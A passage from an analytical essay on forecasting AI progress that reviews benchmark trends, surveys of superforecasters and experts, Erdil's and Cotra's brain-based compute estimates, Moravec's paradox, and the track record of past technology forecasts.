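These studies plot ability against model size, compute or loss, but forecasters need dates. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a jump in ability that requires a tenfold increase in compute is spread over about 17 months. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster than that, so growth in training compute alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

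### A trend built on judgement

The economist Robin Hanson tried to find a trend where no benchmark existed. In an informal poll begun in 2012, he asked researchers with long experience in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

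Hanson's question has an advantage over asking for a date because it concerns a period the researchers lived through and a subject they know. But "5 per cent of the way" has no agreed unit. Two researchers could watch the same progress and report different fractions, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The long estimate also assumes that progress is linear. If the fraction covered doubled every five years instead, a subfield at 5 per cent would reach human level in about 22 years, and one at 10 per cent in about 17.

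The researchers noticed no acceleration, which is some evidence for a straight line, though people judge acceleration poorly without measurements. The forecast is far from resolved, but it implies that between 2012 and 2026, at a constant rate, each subfield should have covered only another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance. This looks much too low for language processing, which in that time went from narrow tools to models that converse and write programs.

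### How forecasters have scored

The best test of forecasts made before ChatGPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI abilities. Three covered scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

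| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The four forecasts aren't independent tests, because if language models in general improve faster than people expect, all four will be too low. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

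Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't outperform trend extrapolation. An older analysis by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also supports combining forecasts, since the platform's combined predictions on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines.

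The tournament result is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it appears. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the four AI questions, since AI performance rose a great deal on all of them. Extending the trend may well have beaten the participants on those questions, but we can't tell from a score that pools them with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices.

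Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better on benchmarks. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. However, they were forecasting only about a year ahead, which left far less time for their forecasts to go wrong.

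The forecasters' success on FrontierMath was partly due to timing. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. AI Digest reports that o3's score of 24 per cent already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. A smooth trend did not help them foresee that jump. People who answered afterwards started from the new score and forecast much higher ones.

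Outdated starting points explain part of the other misses. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35 per cent, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 per cent with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62 per cent. The same gain in log-odds from 45 per cent would have produced a forecast of 71 per cent, so the outdated score accounts for about nine of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short.

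The survey's starting figure for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating the growth rate, which was about 4.8-fold.

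Cotra finished third among the 421 respondents. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue. A year later, her time-horizon forecast began to look too low within weeks, so lowering it to correct for the previous year's benchmark errors would have moved it in the wrong direction.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, industry figures and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 that asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The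 institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

The result is less dramatic than a five-year forecast coming true in weeks. One reader commented under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. A score of 33 per cent on so few problems is compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 per cent. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the size of their error is uncertain.

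The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. When the survey began, the longest time horizon METR had measured at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the longest would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

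Those medians are close to what the slow trend implies. The survey launched on 20 April, 255 days before the end of the year. In that time, a horizon of 1.5 hours grows to 3.5 hours if it doubles every 207 days, and to 5.8 hours if it doubles every 131 days. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, but even the slow trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. For the longer forecast, the experts must have expected growth to slow, or given little weight to the trend.

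### Whether the errors are systematic

Calling these errors systematic means claiming that they share a direction and that it will continue. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives broad support for the first claim. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were also too low. He had argued then that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

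Most groups have therefore underestimated AI progress since 2022, but the AI Digest respondents were close on several benchmarks and too high on one, and Cotra was too high on most. All of this evidence comes from about four years in which growth was fast and may have been speeding up. Even forecasts that extend the long-run trend will be too low in such a period, and they would be too high if growth slowed.

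The record contains even less evidence about why forecasters were wrong. Erdil's argument concerns people who reason from what AI can't yet do, but most of these studies don't establish how people arrived at their forecasts. Some of the Cybench explanations fit his account, but they come from a few dozen people, and other respondents underestimated the score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish it. The revenue forecasts were too low even though many respondents did extrapolate.

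A forecaster therefore shouldn't apply the same correction to every estimate. If she based her estimate on the difficulty of the task or on the seven-month trend, this record is a good reason to move it earlier. If she used the fast recent trend, her estimate already reflects most of this evidence, and correcting it further would count that evidence twice.

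## Estimating from resources when there is no trend

If every system still scores near zero on a task, a forecaster can estimate what the task requires, using the human brain as proof that some amount of computation and experience suffices. Erdil lists four things that should together be enough for any mental task people can do:

1. Computation to run the system: about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a rough estimate of what the brain performs.
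2. Computation to train it: about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>15</sup> per second for the billion or so seconds in a person's first 30 years.
3. Data: as much as a person takes in over a lifetime.
4. A learning algorithm: much smaller than 100 megabytes, and discoverable by some form of evolutionary search using less than 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP.

The genome and physics both limit the algorithm. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes, so DNA can't specify the connections one by one. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, concludes that it encodes the brain's overall layout, some basic instincts and a procedure for learning everything else. On this view, evolution was a search for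 a good way to train a network, rather than the training itself. The 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP figure is a physical ceiling on the useful computation that could have taken place during that search.

According to Erdil, developers can already supply enough compute and data for most tasks. Leading models passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute around 2023, and the largest runs now probably use more than 100 times that. Because these models still can't do everything people can, he infers that their algorithms remain worse than the brain's in many areas.

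This argument is a strong reply to the claim that AI can never do something people do. A good wedding planner has learned the trade from a few hundred weddings at most, so an agent doesn't in principle need to see millions. The argument is much less useful for predicting a date, because it shows only that these resources are enough with the right algorithm, not how long developers will take to find one. A planner also has a body and colleagues who correct her mistakes, and a system without them might need more data than she did.

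### Erdil's calculation

To get a probability, Erdil treats the missing algorithm as the object of a search whose cost nobody knows. He assumes that developers will find it once the total compute they have spent passes some threshold between today's total and 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. He then spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold increase has the same chance of reaching the threshold. If total compute grows from 10<sup>*a*</sup> to 10<sup>*b*</sup> and the upper bound is 10<sup>*u*</sup>, the chance of success along the way is

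*P* = (*b* − *a*) / (*u* − *a*).

In March 2025 he put the total so far at between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and expected it to grow about a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10<sup>30</sup>, that covers three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives 20 per cent. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, it covers three of 19, which gives 16 per cent. The lower starting point already looks too small, since a single large training run now probably uses more.

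Erdil halves the 20 per cent to allow for mistakes in the model and arrives at 10 per cent by 2030. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. They can also spread the cost of training over every copy of a model, whereas each person has to learn from scratch.

The upper bound affects the answer far more than the starting point does. Developers don't have to search as wastefully as evolution, which relied on random mutations and took generations to spread the useful ones. The table shows how the answer changes if a forecaster thinks a smaller search would be enough.

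| Upper bound on the search | Chance from a start of 10<sup>26</sup> | Chance from a start of 10<sup>30</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP | 16% | 20% |
| 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP | 21% | 30% |
| 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP | 33% | 60% |

Lowering the upper bound to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP triples the chance from 20 to 60 per cent, and she has no experimental evidence to show which bound is right. The logarithmic scale is another assumption. If she spread the probability evenly over the number of FLOP instead, about 90 per cent of it would lie between 10<sup>44</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>, and the chance of success by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. A logarithmic scale makes more sense when someone doesn't know even the rough size of a quantity, but the resulting distribution still reflects her ignorance and isn't based on a measurement.

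Estimating a median date also requires a guess about how fast compute will grow after 2030. Starting from 10<sup>30</sup>, the chance reaches 50 per cent once compute has grown by 7.5 orders of magnitude. That would happen around 2037 if compute kept growing a thousandfold every five years, or around 2075 if growth slowed after 2030 to tenfold a decade.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of arrival

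Comparisons with the brain may be more useful for predicting which abilities come first. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is now the name for the observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. He argued that animals have evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and overestimate how hard it is.

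Erdil thinks a skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain how hard it is to automate. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that, for a skill to be hard to automate, getting better at it must also have brought a large reproductive advantage. Better communication brings little advantage if the rest of the species is bad at it. Skills that are both old and valuable for reproduction should take longest to automate. Others should be automated sooner, especially where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

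Nobody can look up how strongly evolution favoured a skill, so Erdil suggests using the gap between typical and top performers with the same amount of training as a rough substitute. Almost everyone walks about equally well, while some mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others. On this basis, he predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Working in person wouldn't be enough to protect a job, because some in-person jobs, such as teaching and pharmacy, don't need unusual dexterity.

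AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics and software, reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and a 12-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks early in 2026. This is only a weak test of the theory, because OpenAI's o3 had already sharply raised the best FrontierMath score a week before Erdil wrote, so a forecaster extending existing trends would also have expected these subjects to advance first.

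Older cases fit Erdil's theory less well. He points out that chatbots arrived before autonomous robots, as the theory implies. But object recognition, an ancient and valuable skill, came in the opposite order, with AI's breakthrough around 2012, about a decade before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Self-driving cars are also on public roads, although driving depends on perception and movement, while in August 2026 Cotra still thought an AI-planned wedding was far off.

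The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox holds. In January 2026 he argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it and that it reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. For example, a set of 400 tasks might contain 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Human difficulty would then give no information about AI difficulty. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the remaining 200 tasks, every task that is easy for people is hard for AI.

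Narayanan is right that there is no evidence that the paradox holds for all tasks. Erdil's argument requires only a narrower claim, since he is ranking tasks that people can do and AI mostly can't. He also rejects the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. The criticism still weakens his argument, because he has no list of tasks, chosen before anyone knew the results, on which his ranking did better than chance.

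Narayanan suggests that a task's difficulty for AI depends on whether it has fixed rules and quick, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which it won, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments can't find out immediately which were good. His account matches Erdil's on chess and most of mathematics, but Erdil expects AI to affect scientific research and running a company early, while Narayanan expects them to remain difficult. A forecaster choosing between the two accounts will therefore learn more from those fields than from another mathematics score. Narayanan also warns against assuming that robots will stay clumsy, since people once made the same assumption about computer vision.

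The paradox becomes harder to test when people apply it more broadly. In a summary of a podcast with Erdil, Epoch AI applies it to agency and common sense, which remained difficult for AI as its reasoning improved. That may be correct, but after AI fails at a task, anyone can decide that the missing skill must be evolutionarily old. A forecaster who uses the paradox should write down her ranking of tasks before she sees how AI does on them.

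### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec also used the brain to predict a date. He estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the computers arrived in 2008, two years early. Human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec forecast the hardware very well but assumed that the software would soon follow.

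In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He combined this with Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power for a given price, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions in his book from that year and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. The volunteers' results are some evidence for his judgement about technology, but they don't show whether his estimate for the brain is right.

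His date has not yet come, but it looks less extreme now than it did in 1999. If it proves right, his reasoning will have been only partly right, because he was counting on cheap computers and recent progress has depended on giant data centres. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain by 2023.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast of this kind. She asked when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, describes her method. She estimated how much computation the brain performs and how much would be needed to train a comparable neural network with 2020 algorithms. She lowered that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms,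 then worked out when a developer could afford it.

The training requirement was the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI explains that Cotra used six estimates of it, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Three more start from a network as powerful as the brain and apply known relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. They differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change has improved the system, which could be a few words for a chatbot but months of work for an agent that runs projects. The last uses the size of the genome.

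Cotra weighted the six and combined them into a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimates to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median around 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

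In February 2026, Alexander returned to the 2020 model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then most estimates he heard ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him. To find the mistake, he used John Crox's review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Both versions depend on effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The table compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's later measurements. The forecast for compute alone is implied by the other two figures in its column.

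| Quantity | Forecast growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Errors in a growth rate compound, so they greatly change the forecast date. Effective compute takes about 22 years to rise by 12 orders of magnitude if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

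Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on general ability. The measured rate implies a halving about every eight months. Later research suggested that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

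Alexander's explanation may be incomplete. In a comment he highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed to another weak estimate. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however much algorithms improved in between.

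Another reader suggested in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure might have kept Cotra's date late enough to seem respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she could do little to adjust that number. The reader answered that Cotra found several other ways to shorten her forecast in 2022, so the model could have produced a different date from the start. The exchange shows that one model can produce many defensible dates, though it can't settle what her motives were.

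The retrospective can check growth rates against later measurements, but not how much compute AGI requires, because there is no agreement that AGI has been built. The recalculated date of 2030 fits current opinion, which is much weaker evidence than an outcome. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, that would not strictly refute Cotra's forecast, since she gave about a 10 per cent chance of it arriving by then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that her range was too narrow because she used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

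### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks such corrections can't fix the method. In his 2021 essay of imagined conversations with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others, he says of brain-based dates, "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much compute developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. An error in either of those two can make the predicted date badly wrong.

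He argues that the brain's use of computation is a poor guide by comparing it with the brain's use of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about it. He also thinks that estimates like Cotra's will predictably be too high, because researchers keep learning, and by the time they had enough computation for her route they would have found one that needs less.

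The comparison with energy goes too far. Adding compute has reliably improved neural networks for years, and Alexander credits it with much of the progress since 2020. Supplying more electricity to the same chips would not have had that effect. A forecaster therefore has some reason to treat compute as a measure of progress, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much compute is enough.

Another reply is that estimates based on the brain give a rough latest date for human-level AI. Once developers can afford a brute-force route, they will take it or a cheaper one, so the estimate doesn't require them to build AI in the way Cotra described. This argument works only if the brute-force route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that even a brain-sized version of the GPT models of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

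Neither side has been completely right. Yudkowsky said that Cotra's median was too late, and most forecasters now agree. He expected AI to arrive sooner because of a new approach, whereas Alexander thinks developers got most of the way by scaling up and refining the old one. Some of Alexander's critics count reasoning models as a new approach, which would support Yudkowsky's view. Among forecasts based on the brain, Moravec's date was too early and Cotra's was probably too late.

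Yudkowsky added Platt's law, a joke that people always predict human-level AI 30 years ahead. Kurzweil's date was exactly 30 years away and Cotra's was 32, but Moravec's was 22, and Crox got a date only five years away by running Davidson's model with new measurements. Forecasters who use the method don't have to answer "30 years", but they have enough freedom to reach that answer if they expect it.

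Forecasters have started to replace the brain in these models where they have better evidence. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will become so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Its model estimates the compute this requires from METR's time horizons instead of from neurons or evolution. Plumbing has no comparable series of measurements. Human plumbers show that the job is possible with a brain's resources, but a calculation based on those resources can only narrow the arrival of a robot plumber to a range several decades wide.

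## What forecasts of other technologies show

If people who predicted aircraft, reactors or solar panels usually gave too much weight to what did not yet work, a forecaster has some reason to expect the same mistake about AI. Studies that score whole collections of forecasts have found mixed results, though the best-known stories suggest that people did usually make this mistake.

### Newcomb, Rutherford and Clarke

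In magazine essays of 1901 and 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody could build a practical flying machine from known materials and engines. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He concluded that a machine big enough for a person would need a new metal or a new source of power.

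The scaling law is correct, but a wing's lift also rises with the square of its speed. The doubled machine can carry its eightfold weight by flying about 41 per cent faster (√2), which takes roughly 11 times the power (8 × √2). The actual limit was how much power an engine could deliver per kilogram, and petrol engines were improving fast. Within two months of the second essay, the Wright brothers flew with a 12-horsepower engine and wings they had shaped using wind-tunnel tests.

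In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released far more energy than the proton carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the apparatus used much more energy than it produced. A bigger machine of the same kind would not have removed this limitation. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons to hit others. Nobody then knew of a material that would do this. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in 1938, and the first nuclear reactor ran in 1942.

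Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, used both men as examples in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He accused Newcomb of a failure of nerve, in which someone has the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Rutherford's was a failure of imagination, in which the vital fact is still undiscovered and the expert doesn't allow for its existence. A forecaster can guard against a failure of nerve by redoing the calculation assuming better engines. Calculation won't prevent a failure of imagination, but she can leave some probability for discoveries.

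Clarke also listed inventions that people had long expected and others that surprised everyone, such as X-rays. The list of expected inventions, which Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces, includes submarines and telephones but also immortality, invisibility and communication with the dead. The fact that people have long imagined a technology is little evidence that it will arrive.

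### Denials that nobody remembers

People remember Newcomb and Rutherford because they were wrong, while no one quotes anyone who correctly said in 1967 that nobody would be hibernating by the year 2000. A writer might need perhaps 20 examples for a chapter on the folly of experts. Given 1,000 predictions that a technology would not arrive, the writer could find those examples whether 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the predictions were wrong, so famous failures don't show how often such predictions fail.

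In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had habitually trusted present limitations too much, the predictions of no change should have been less accurate.

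### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The experts gave good ratings to the forecasts of business use of computers and satellite broadcasts into homes, and some of the worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

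Someone who had rejected every forecast on the list would therefore have been right on about 55 of them, more than Kahn and Wiener were. But they would have been wrong on most of the forecasts about computers and communication, where Albright reports that about 80 per cent were correct, compared with half or less in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. He rejects this reading because they described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have given the first list a higher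 probability than that.

Many of their errors seem to come from extending past progress. The economist John Kay points out that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more progress than happened. He thinks such a projection would have been too low only in electronics. Albright attributes the forecasts' good record in computing to trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already established in 1967, and he advises forecasters to look for such trends.

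### How the scoring rule changes the result

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed a study of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and managed to verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods in the sample beat a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But Mullins couldn't build a model that used a forecast's attributes to predict whether it would succeed.

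*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same project, reports that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. It also provides the most direct evidence on whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, finding that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. This result may leave out some of the most optimistic forecasts, since an event that never happens has no date to compare with the prediction.

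Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though the rule allowed them larger errors.

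Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for near misses, and the average score was 76 per cent. A technology counted as existing if anyone in a developed country had qualified a working system through tests, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. A prediction could also get full credit if the technology arrived years early, which Fye and colleagues would have counted as a failure. Because of these differences in scoring, the gap between 76 and 14 per cent is weak evidence about which group of forecasters was better.

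In a like-for-like comparison within Kott and Perconti's sample, predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matches Albright's result for computing.

Kott and Perconti admit that they did not count the technologies that arrived although no one on their list had predicted them. The same problem affects most studies of this kind. A list of expected inventions can show that a forecaster expected too much, but not what he failed to expect. Only about five of the 81 statements predicted that something would not happen, such as the claim that networks would be unable to distribute imagery on the battlefield. However, in one small study they describe, forecasters predicted in 1981 that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine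 would not, and 30 years later 13 of the 18 predictions were right.

### Why the records are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check, and the actual level was about 370. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check when nobody has kept the right statistics.

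He also found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting 50 per cent right is excellent if the forecaster gave each prediction a 50 per cent chance, but terrible if they gave each one 90 per cent. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the predictions were. He isn't convinced by the random-guess comparison that Fye and colleagues used. Most of the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their predictions.

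Open Philanthropy paid Mullins for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, which appeared in 2018. The study counted every forecast as a claim that an event would first occur in about a given year, which led to some odd results. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it, though he thinks others could rescore its forecasts using better rules.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

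Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from their non-fiction. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones. Arb rated a prediction as difficult if it went beyond existing trends or was oddly detailed.

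| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky considers the futurists' record respectable for writers who made casual guesses decades ahead. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Clarke, who warned about failures of nerve, was too optimistic when he predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

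The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He chose them from a list on Wikipedia and estimated that Ray Kurzweil's predictions were 7 per cent accurate, Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. He thought they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about and exaggerated the evidence to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year per year. The actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

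Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they studied different people, but how predictions are scored matters at least as much. Admirers of Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly correct. Luu scored the same list and got the 7 per cent. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. In the volunteer check that Armstrong and colleagues described, Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were right about as often as wrong. In the other assessment, which covered his forecasts for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

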